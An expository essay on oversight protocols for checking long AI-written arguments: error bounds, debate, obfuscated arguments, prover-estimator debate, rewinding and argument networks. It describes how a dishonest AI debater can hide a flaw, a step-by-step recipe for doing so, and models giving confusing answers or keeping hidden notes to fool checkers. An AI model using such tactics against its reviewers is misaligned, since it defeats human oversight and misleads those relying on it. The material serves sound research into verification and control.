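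The simple sum bound is too weak when an argument has two separate paths to its conclusion. If each path has three nodes with doubts of 10%, the bound guarantees only 40%, although one path alone would guarantee 70%. Adams and Levine give a sharper bound, which divides the doubt about each node by the size of a group of nodes. The group is the smallest one that includes the node and would leave the conclusion unsupported if all its members failed, but not if any one of them held. In a single chain, any one failure leaves the conclusion unsupported, so each doubt counts in full. With two separate paths, it takes a failure in each, so each doubt counts half, and the six halves add up to 30%. If the paths share their first node, its doubt counts in full and the other four count half, which again gives 30%. The guarantee is 70% in all three cases, so a second path does not raise it unless we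 assume some independence between the nodes.

An author can also make an argument more robust by claiming less. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each say they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats requires every report to be right, which has a probability of about two in a billion if errors are independent. The weaker conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats holds even if 99 reports are wrong. Its probability is at least 80% however the errors are related, and far higher if they are independent.

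Real networks are too complex for this kind of arithmetic. Six nodes have only 64 combinations of right and wrong, but 200 nodes have more than any computer could list. Barstad suggests a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the exact calculation with repeated random trials. A program gives each node a probability of being wrong and, in each trial, randomly marks the node right or wrong according to that probability. It then checks whether the nodes marked right are enough to get from the assumptions to the conclusion.

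In the example with two separate paths, the program might mark the second step of the first path as wrong in one round and everything else as right. The conclusion still stands because the second path is intact. In another round, it might mark one step in each path as wrong, so neither path supports the conclusion. Over 10,000 rounds, the conclusion would stand in about 9,300, give or take a few dozen. If the paths share their first step, the program makes one draw for that step instead of two, and the figure drops to about 8,700.

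The program has to account for the shared step. If the author writes the same inference twice in different words, a program that treats the two versions as separate nodes will report 93% when it should report 87%. To address this, Barstad proposes that the program estimate how much an error in one node raises the chance of an error in another.

These figures estimate how often the network *establishes* its conclusion, not how often the conclusion is true. In the 7% of rounds where both paths fail, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. If it were true in half of those rounds, its overall probability would be over 96%. Similarly, in the chain of 200 steps, the probability that all the nodes are right is 13%, so the conclusion is at least 13% likely to be true and may be much more likely.

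### When errors go together

The 93% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. In the table, every step still has a 90% chance of being valid, and only the relationship between errors changes.

| How the errors are related | At least one path holds |
|---|---|
| All six steps are independent | 93% |
| Each step in one path is right or wrong together with a step in the other | 73% |
| The three steps of a path are right or wrong together, but the paths are independent | 99% |
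| All six steps are right or wrong together | 90% |
| The worst case | 70% |

Several errors that occur together on the same path do no more harm than one, because a single error already breaks the path. Clustering even helps, since the same number of errors then spoils fewer rounds. But errors that occur on both paths together remove the benefit of having two. The usual warning about correlated errors therefore applies to back-up arguments but not to a single chain.

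Nodes in different paths can easily share errors. They may rely on the same misunderstood definition, or the same reviewer may have judged both. In most cases the same AI system wrote both, with the same gaps in its knowledge. The doubts that go into the calculation may also be too low if the system is trying for a high score. Reviewers who are right about 99% of ordinary steps may do much worse on steps that the system picked because reviewers tend to accept them.

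Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it depends on independence without saying so. They take three premises, each with a doubt of 10%, and the conclusion that at least two of them are true. If errors are independent, the doubt about the conclusion is 2.8%, but without that assumption it could be as high as 15%. In a more extreme example, ten items are compared in all 45 possible pairs, and each comparison is evidence that the two items are identical. If each comparison has a doubt of 10%, the doubt about the conclusion that all ten are identical could be as high as 50%. But if errors in the comparisons are independent, and every way of grouping the items was equally likely beforehand, the doubt is no more than 2%, even when each comparison has only a two-thirds chance of being correct. Most of the argument's strength therefore comes from a factual assumption about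 how errors arise, even though the argument looks like pure logic. In a network, that assumption should be a node that somebody reviews.

### Errors in the checking itself

A reviewer can also test the conclusion directly, by checking things that would be different if it were false. These checks can also give wrong answers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many checks a person needs when a language model is defending a claim and the person sometimes makes mistakes.

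One example is a conference schedule that, according to the model, has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, such as no speaker being in two places at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails.

Suppose there are 10 requirements, at least one of which fails if the claim is false. A random draw then has at least a 10% chance of picking a requirement that fails. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a false claim fails a check at least 9.5% of the time and passes at most 90.5% of the time. In general, if a correctly executed check passes a false claim with a probability of at most *q*, and the person executes it correctly with a probability of at least *c*, then a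 false claim passes with a probability of at most

*q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).*

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a running score for the evidence. The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*, which is about 1.105 here. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ, the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5%. The score is 19.98 after 30 passed checks, so the organiser needs 31. If the organiser runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim by default, which does not mean that it is false.

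The paper's first theorem is that this rule accepts a false claim with a probability of at most δ, whatever the model outputs. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all of it on every check. If the claim is false, each bet has at most a 90.5% chance of returning $1.105 per dollar and otherwise loses everything, so the gambler's average holding never rises above $1. The chance of reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because a gambler who reached it more often and stopped there would average more than $1. This holds even if the rounds are not independent, and the organiser can stop at any time.

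The second theorem concerns true claims. Suppose that in each round an honest model gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, and that the score reaches the threshold after *K* passed checks. The organiser then accepts a true claim with probability at least (*a* × *c*) to the power of *K*. With perfect answers (*a* = 1) and 95% execution (*c* = 0.95), this lower bound for 31 checks is 0.95 to the power of 31, or about 20%. The protection against false claims is good, but the organiser may reject a true schedule about four times out of five, because any of the 31 comparisons might go wrong.

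More checks make false acceptance less likely but false rejection more likely, so a review can be too short or too long. Zhang and colleagues call the lengths that meet the targets for both errors the "effective region". In one of their examples, it runs from 2 to 11 checks. For the schedule, no length meets both targets if the organiser also wants to accept true claims at least 80% of the time, because that allows at most 4 checks and the false-acceptance target requires at least 31. To meet both, the organiser would need to carry out about 99.25% of checks correctly, and the review would then take 29 checks.

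Reading the whole list would be better here. If the organiser checks each of the 10 requirements once, they are sure to reach the one that fails, and they miss it at most 5% of the time. This gives the same protection with 10 checks instead of 31, and a guaranteed 60% chance of accepting a true schedule. The advantage also holds for longer lists. When only one item is wrong, holding false acceptance to 5% takes about three times as many random draws as there are items, even if the organiser never makes a mistake. With 100 requirements and 90% execution, Zhang and colleagues find that it takes 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if the organiser follows up suspicions in four rounds out of five and draws at random only in the fifth.

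### When several small checks beat one big one

Random checks work much better when each one can catch an error anywhere in the claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers. A language model outputs C as the product of A and B, and each matrix has 20 rows and 20 columns. Multiplying A by B directly would show whether C is correct, but takes 15,600 additions and multiplications.

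In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking whether C is the product of the matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list of twenty 0s and 1s, multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the list. The two answers always agree if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong. When C is wrong, at least one of its entries differs from the true product, and one number in the random list multiplies that entry. Changing only that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so they can agree for at most one of the two values.

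Each of these checks is weaker than doing the whole multiplication, since it misses a wrong C up to half the time, but a false claim has to pass all of them. The paper compares five such checks with one direct multiplication, given the same total effort. The targets are to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

| | Accepts a false claim, at most | Accepts a true claim, at least |
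|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet both targets. Using four would accept too many false claims, and using six would reject too many true ones. Direct multiplication is exact on paper, but it fails because the person is assumed to carry it out correctly only 93.8% of the time.

Small checks work better than a single large one only if they meet two conditions. Together they must be strong enough, which means that *q̄* raised to the power of the number of checks is at most δ. They must also be easy enough that a true claim survives all of them. In this example, the person has to carry out each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, while 95% would have been enough for the large one. The person also has less effort to spend on each small check, so splitting up the work helps only if it makes each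 piece much easier.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a reviewer's reliability rises with effort and expertise and falls exponentially with the amount the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. They chose the numbers for illustration. When they halve the assumed mental load of the direct multiplication, a reviewer using that method accepts a false claim at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time. This single check then meets both targets and does better on true claims than the five small checks. The example therefore proves that several local checks can beat one overall check, but nobody has made the measurements needed to tell whether they do for real reviewers. The paper's simulations can't provide those measurements, because language models play both parts.

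The figure for *c* is also harder to obtain than an ordinary success rate, because it has to hold in every round and after any conversation, even when the model gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the reviewer. A reviewer who gets 95% of checks right on average might get 99% right when the answers are clear and 60% right when they are not. If the model can choose to give unclear answers, the safe figure for *c* is 60%.

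## Finding one wrong step without reading them all

At three minutes a node, a reviewer would need 50,000 hours to read a network of a million nodes. People can read only a small part of it, and if a single node is wrong, almost any selection will miss it. An AI system that can identify where the argument is weak could direct reviewers there, or a program could pick nodes at random. Both methods can work, but neither helps much with a long chain in which every step has to hold, unless someone knows where the bad step is.

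### Letting an opponent choose

In recursive debate, one AI system splits a claim into smaller claims that together imply it. An opposing system picks one of these to dispute. The first system then splits that claim, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. That judgement decides the debate. If each split halves the argument, a million-step argument takes 20 rounds.

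*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a piece of software. An opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces the function through that input, and the opponent disputes the line that calls a library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs, without needing to understand the rest of the code.

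For a smaller example, suppose a system claims that 8051 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a divisor between 2 and its square root. The square root of 8051 is just under 90, so the system only has to show that 8051 has no divisor from 2 to 89. It splits this into eight claims, each covering eleven numbers, with ranges 2–12, 13–23 and so on up to 79–89. The first seven claims are true, but the last is false because 8051 is 83 times 97. An opponent who knows this disputes the last claim and then picks out 83, so the judge does one division instead of 88.

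Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that a judge with little time can use it to settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory. This holds even if the computation would take longer than anyone could wait. But they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always work out which part of an argument is false.

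### Knowing that there is a flaw but not where

Discovering that an argument contains a flaw is often much easier than locating the flaw. If 8051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by 8051 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 2,274, which a computer can work out with about a dozen squarings. So 8051 is not prime, and one of the eight claims must be false, but the calculation doesn't show that it is the one about 79–89.

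The opponent can factor 8051 by trying every divisor, but it can't do this for a number hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of Fermat's idea, still shows quickly that such a number is not prime, but no published method can find the factors of a well-chosen number of that size on an ordinary computer. RSA-2048, a public challenge number with 2,048 binary digits, is the product of two primes that nobody has found. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher working with Claude set a record in September 2026 by factoring a number with 896 binary digits.

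A dishonest system can therefore claim that RSA-2048 is prime and split the possible divisors into two ranges, placed so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be in either. The opponent knows that one range contains a factor, but can only guess which. If the guess is wrong, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and the dishonest system wins. After 20 such splits, the opponent has about one chance in a million of having guessed right every time. Questioning the dishonest system doesn't help, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. An argument with a hidden flaw like this is called obfuscated.

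### The debates between people

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they tested debate on people. *Debate update* describes how their debaters argued about physics questions before judges who knew less physics. Judges hired through an online platform made poor decisions, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the team added a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

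The team spent much of its effort closing loopholes. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team made both sides state explicit claims and objections, and chose one objection to pursue in the next round. Some debaters made claims that were each true but misleading together. To let opponents dispute what the claims implied, the team added a question to each round about which answer they supported.

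Other debaters made an ambiguous statement early on and decided later what it meant. With an AI system, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and question that copy later. The copy can't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. The researchers couldn't copy people, so they questioned a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

These rules did not stop debaters from hiding flaws. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a hidden flaw for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. To find the flaw, a reader has to go through every node, because it isn't clear at the early branches which half contains it.

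They also give a recipe in which the debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

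In formal logic, the recipe hides exactly one false claim. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim X. They pick some unrelated claim B that nobody can settle and assert two things:

1. If B, then X.
2. If "if B, then X" is true, then X is true.

To defend a false claim X, a debater can choose another claim B and make two assertions that together imply X. The first is that if B is true, X is true, and the second is that if B is false, X is true. Exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. Anyone who gives B a 50% chance of being true must therefore give each assertion a 50% chance of being the false one. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, with a new claim in place of B. A true assertion splits into two true ones, and a false one splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one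 is false.

Honest long arguments can look the same as dishonest ones, so a judge can't solve the problem by distrusting all long arguments. The team partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, and less than half of each tree took about 30 nodes. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which the team thought was probably unreasonable. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and almost every step the judge looks at is correct.

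Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example itself would fool a judge. The honest side can prove that its test for primes works and can argue that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The physics debaters had no such argument. An expert may feel, from experience with similar problems, that one approach is messy, but can't turn that feeling into steps a layperson could check.

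The experiments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Barnes and Christiano report no success rates, and when a reader asked whether other physics experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose a mistake. The argument must be either short enough that the search would find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believed that the arguments for many important decisions meet neither condition.

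In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided hidden flaws by requiring debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but the debaters can no longer avoid writing the full argument, which may be enormous.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, one system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

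1. The prover says whether the main claim is true or false, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more closely they agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
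4. A program draws one combination at random, using those probabilities, and works out whether the claim would then be true. The result counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If it differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two systems repeat the process with that one, for higher stakes.
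6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and that judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the prover claims that a huge number is prime, but both systems have the result of a quick test showing that it isn't. The prover splits the possible divisors into eight ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It gives each range a 7/8 chance of containing no factor, because exactly one range contains a factor and it could be any of the eight.

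The prover picks a range and bets that 7/8 is too low. It wins 1/8 if the range is clear and loses 7/8 if not. Since the range is clear seven times in eight, the average gain is zero. The opposite bet also averages zero. In the full protocol, the systems split the range further before a person checks a single number, but the principle is the same. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the factor is.

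An honest prover must also be able to win. Suppose 40 of 60 studies found a drug effective, and the prover claims that most of them did. A dishonest estimator gives this claim a probability of zero. To be consistent, it has to make at least ten of the 40 positive studies come out false in every draw, because otherwise more than half of the 60 would still be positive. Its average probability for those 40 studies is therefore at most 75%. The prover picks one with a probability of 75% or less and bets that the probability is too low. When a person confirms the study, the prover wins at least 0.25. If the estimator instead gives accurate probabilities for the studies, they contradict the zero it gave the main claim, and the prover wins by betting on that contradiction.

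This works because the claim about the drug doesn't depend heavily on any one study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts can produce only limited doubt about the whole. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, however the errors are related. Then

*probability that the claim's answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.*

For the drug, ρ is 4, because a doubt of 25% about each positive study is just enough to overturn the majority every time. For a claim that needs all of 60 steps, ρ is 60, because doubts about the steps add up, the same way they limit confidence in a long chain. A dishonest estimator could deny the claim while doubting each step by only 1/60, which would leave the prover very little to win.

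The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round because the estimator's error can shrink by that factor. A prover that is honest throughout then always wins enough in the end to make up for any earlier losses.

The main theorem compares the rewards for honest and dishonest provers. If the argument is ρ-stable and has *d* levels of splitting, and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/256. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that answers only 70% of questions correctly earns an average of at most 0.7/256 + η, where η is small. This limit applies even when the prover's arguments are unstable and contain hidden flaws.

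The estimator can make η smaller by doing more computation. The computation the theorem allows for grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. With eight subclaims, the second factor is about 17 million. With 60, it is far more than any computer could handle, so the theorem is useful only when the prover splits claims into a few parts at a time.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original theorem. They changed the definition of stability to use the probability of each subclaim on its own instead of its probability given other subclaims.

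The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists, but the method in the proof can't be used to build one because it requires the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each one, and that the best estimator depends on what the prover does, which makes training harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ask how to handle systematic errors by human judges and how to stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims.

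Critics mainly object that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano found, which is how to tell an honest, delicate argument from a dishonest one that looks just like it. The protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in return for safety, and think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. That suspicion seems reasonable for evidence about a drug, but less so for mathematics, where a correct proof depends on every one of its steps.

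### Measuring how much depends on each part

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The opponent no longer needs to estimate whether anything is true.

The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed on the rule for combining these answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". If the combined answers contradict the prover's own claim, the prover loses at once. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the claim is to wrong answers, and the prover also loses if the sensitivity is above a limit ρ. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats on that subclaim until one small claim is left for a person to judge.

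The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of subclaims whose answers would change the result if they were all wrong. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

In the drug example, only sets that include at least ten of the 40 positive studies would overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/10 on each positive study is enough, and the total is 4. When a claim needs all 60 of its subclaims, any one of them could overturn it alone, so each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 60.

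| The claim is true if | Subclaims the prover says are true | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 60 subclaims are true | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| more than 30 are true | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| more than 30 are true | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| more than 30 are true | 60 | 30 | 2 |

The opponent picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's claim is false, correcting its wrong answers would change the result, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the answers is at most ρ. The opponent therefore picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same is true at the next level, so after *d* levels

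*probability of catching a false claim ≥ 1/ρ^d.*

Suppose the prover splits claims three times, into 60 parts each time, which makes 216,000 small claims at the bottom level. If the sensitivity is 4 throughout, one debate catches a false main claim with a probability of at least 1/64. Running 191 debates catches it with a probability of at least 95%, and a person has to judge at most one small claim per debate. If every claim needed all 60 of its parts, the guaranteed probability for one debate would be only 1 in 216,000, and reaching 95% would take about 647,000 debates, so it would be quicker to read all the small claims.

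This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and following the rules is the opponent's best strategy whatever the prover does. The opponent doesn't need any insight into the subject, and nobody has to know where to look for a flaw, so it no longer matters if the flaw is hidden. Because the links and rules in an argument network are explicit, an ordinary program could often act as the opponent.

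The prover still has to find an argument with low sensitivity, and an honest prover that can't find one will lose. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each of the smallest claims corresponds to a different question, then being right at least 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgements. In the example with a sensitivity of 4, the minimum is 58 judgements, and their protocol uses 191. The proof assumes that the only way to learn a person's answer is to ask. A better protocol would have to drop this assumption, or use some other structure in the problem, such as the prover's limited computing power.

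### Sampling without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. But people most need to check AI systems when they can't be sure that any of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues therefore let the checker question a single system that may be lying.

Some computations depend on many outside answers. For example, an AI system might write a long legal contract, and a lawyer might say whether each passage is acceptable. Such a computation is *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change.

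Suppose a result could change only if more than 10% of the answers were different. A prover who claims a false result has to supply answers that lead to it, so more than 10% of those answers must be false. A checker who picks 29 answers at random and compares each with a lawyer's answer will find a false one more than 95% of the time, since the chance of picking only true ones is less than 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. Checking 29 is enough whether there are a thousand answers or a billion.

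A prover can cheat this simple procedure in two ways. If it learns which answers the checker will look at, it can answer those questions truthfully and the rest falsely. It can also give true answers but combine them wrongly. Chen and colleagues have the prover send short summaries of its answers at the start, so that it can't easily change them later, and then prove that it combined them correctly. This is harder when one answer determines the next question, because the checker must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions. One of their protocols works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it needs more answers from people when the questions depend on each other in many stages. Another doesn't need these extra answers but relies on cryptography.

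AI systems allow a simpler solution, because a developer can save a model's exact state and restore it later, leaving the model with no memory of what happened in between. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to stop the prover from adapting its answers to the checker's other questions. The prover works out its full list of answers and a record of how it combined them, but doesn't send them. The checker then saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Since the prover never knows what else the checker has asked, it can do no better than if it had written everything down in advance. This fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

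Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a small image-recognition task. The outside answers came from a program that guesses a handwritten digit from only six of the image's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation gave this program many different sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. For a typical image, changing the result would have required changing about 30% of the answers.

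The number of answers in the computation ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2^26). At every size, the checker looked up a median of 74 to 80 of them, most often about 76. This limited the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. At the largest size, the checker took an eighth as long as doing the whole computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

The test shows that the protocol runs and that the work it requires grows as expected, but it was an easy case because the researchers chose images for which the result was robust. They also point out that a checker could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many answers without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more than count the answers, or uses them to decide what to ask next. No person or language model supplied any of the answers. The researchers also did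 not count the time it would take to save and restore a large model.

### Why a plain chain gains nothing

Suppose a chain has 200 steps and one is invalid. A reviewer who reads 20 of them at random has a 10% chance of seeing the invalid one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must read 190. If the argument failed only when at least 20 steps were invalid, reading 29 would be enough.

Choosing steps more cleverly doesn't help unless someone knows where the flaw is. Suppose a checker reads 20 of the 200 steps, chosen by any method, when all the steps are valid. At least one step must come up in no more than 10% of reviews. If that step alone were invalid, then in at least 90% of reviews the checker would see exactly the same things as before and couldn't tell that the argument was flawed.

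Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved a general result of this kind in 2025. As Chen and colleagues explain it, no efficient proof system can work for every computation that depends on outside answers, because some results depend on all of the answers being right, and the checker would have to verify every one. According to Guan and colleagues, this is true even if the dishonest prover has limited computing power.

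Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against reviewers' occasional mistakes, but asking more people makes a chain harder to sample, because the conclusion still depends on every step. If five people review each of 200 steps, there are 1,000 answers, and a prover can hide one bad step by misreporting three of the five answers about it. A random sample would have to include about 630 of the 1,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those three.

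An author can make the argument itself robust by finding more evidence, so that the conclusion survives when some steps fail. The author can also claim less, as in the telephone survey of Democrats.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

If a computer can check a proof, the author can rewrite the proof so that even a single error affects a large part of it. A checker can then find the error by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The rewritten proof is called a probabilistically checkable proof.

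A short list of bits shows how one error can spread across many entries. Suppose the correct list is 1, 0, 1, but someone has written 1, 0, 0. A checker who looks at one random position will find the error a third of the time. Now suppose the author writes a table that records, for every possible group of positions, whether the group contains an odd or even number of 1s. There are eight groups, counting the empty one, and four of them include the third position. The table for the wrong list differs from the correct table in those four entries, so checking one random entry reveals the error half the time. The chance would still be half for a list of a million bits with one mistake. Freivalds's method for checking matrix multiplication uses the same principle.

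The prover might write a table that doesn't come from any list. To test for this, the checker can look up two random groups, then the group of positions that belong to exactly one of them. The third entry must be even if the first two match, and odd if they don't. Similar tests check that the underlying list is a valid proof.

The table in this example grows far too quickly, since a list of 200 bits would need 2^200 entries. Much shorter encodings exist. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved that any proof a computer can check step by step can be rewritten, without becoming vastly longer, so that a checker can test it by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the test ten times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim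 to less than one in a thousand.

Argument networks can't use this method for steps that people judge. A reviewer can judge step 17 on its own, but would have to judge all 100 steps in a group to say whether the number of valid ones is odd or even, so there is no quick way to check an entry in the table. Guan and colleagues use an encoding of this general kind in their rewinding protocol to check how the prover combined the outside answers. They still have to check the outside answers by sampling, which is why they need the result to be robust.

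Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, where a program can check every step, and use debate for the parts that need human judgement. A long chain of steps would then do no harm in the mathematical parts, but the rest of the argument would still have to hold even if a few answers were wrong.

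## Scoring networks by predicted agreement and testing for contradictions

Debate and random sampling save work because people judge only a small part of an argument. In Barstad's design, every node gets a judgement, but programs supply most of them by predicting what people would say. People could then rely on arguments too long for anyone to read, if the predictions are accurate and the people being predicted are usually right. The predictions can be tested by comparing them with people's actual answers, as in some experiments with language models. Finding out whether the people are right is much harder, and most of the design deals with that problem.

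### The procedure

1. An AI system receives a claim and builds the highest-scoring network for it that it can.
2. Other systems predict how particular people would answer questions about each node, using information about those people.
3. A program called the score function turns the predictions, along with other facts about the network, into a score.
4. The AI system does the same for the opposite claim. If both networks score high, nobody should trust the score function.
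5. People change the score function, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and repeat the test.

A prediction system does not have to predict every answer, but it must not be overconfident. Barstad suggests building several systems on different principles and using a prediction only when they agree. Two systems could also bet against each other on what people will answer, with confident bets winning or losing more.

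Testing the predictions means showing nodes to people, and Barstad worries that a very capable AI system could manipulate anyone who reads its work. The nodes would therefore stay hidden by default, and early tests would use arguments written by people. But a system that predicts reactions to human arguments well may still fail to predict reactions to arguments that an AI system has designed to win agreement.

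### What goes into the score

In *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, the score function gives more weight to the agreement of reviewers who are hard to fool. To find them, a program looks for people who, according to the predictions, would seldom accept both sides of a contradiction. It has to leave out anyone who avoids contradictions by always answering "I don't know".

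Even rare disagreement among these reviewers can be a warning. Suppose fewer than 0.1% of them reject a typical node, but 1% reject a particular one. That node still has 99% support, but its rejection rate is more than ten times the usual rate, which suggests something is wrong with it. The group does have to be large enough to test the predictions on.

The program can also predict what people would say at their best. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* suggests predicting their answers as if they were rested, had high blood sugar, had just read about the common mistakes for this type of step, and had to think for a minimum time before answering.

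Some of the questions reviewers answer are about the wording and the links. One is whether the argument in one box has the statement in another box as its conclusion. Another is whether they still see more than one way to interpret the word "number" after reading its definition, and whether choosing another interpretation would change their confidence in the claim. The score function can use these answers to lower the score of a node that nearly everyone accepts but that people understand differently.

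The shape of the network also matters because it determines how doubts about the nodes combine. The score function could estimate their combined effect with a Monte Carlo method.

### Argument templates

A score function can also limit which arguments an AI system may use. Barstad thinks it is better to list what is allowed than what is forbidden, since nobody can foresee every trick. The list would consist of templates, each with a fixed wording and a few blanks. One example is:

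- [Thing] is to be categorized as [category 1].
- All things that are to be categorized as [category 1] are also to be categorized as [category 2].
- Therefore, [thing] is to be categorized as [category 2].

Filling in a template with "Socrates", "human" and "mortal" gives the familiar argument that Socrates is mortal. The AI system chooses only the names, so it can't add a persuasive aside or leave out a premise. A strict score function gives zero to any network with a node that fits no template. Barstad wants as few templates as possible, each restrictive but useful for many subjects.

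The Socrates template makes every step valid as long as each name keeps the same meaning. Someone still has to judge whether all humans are mortal, so the risk of error lies in the assumptions and definitions rather than the steps.

Researchers already use looser rules of this kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the instructions for an AI judge of mathematical answers allow a solution to use facts from a typical undergraduate degree without proof. The judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on a more advanced result without proving it, because the system that wrote the solution might have invented the result. The judge decides what counts as advanced, which leaves more room for disagreement than a template would.

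### Wiggle room and reach

*Wiggle room* is Barstad's term for the extent to which contradictory claims can both have high-scoring networks. A score function's *reach* is the range of questions on which an AI system can build a high-scoring network for at least one answer. A good score function has little wiggle room and a wide reach.

Suppose people want to know which whole numbers from 2 to 1,000 are prime. At first, the score function accepts only one form of argument, which shows that a number isn't prime by giving two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to it. Nobody can use this form to argue for a falsehood, but it also can't show that a number is prime, so its reach is the 831 numbers that aren't.

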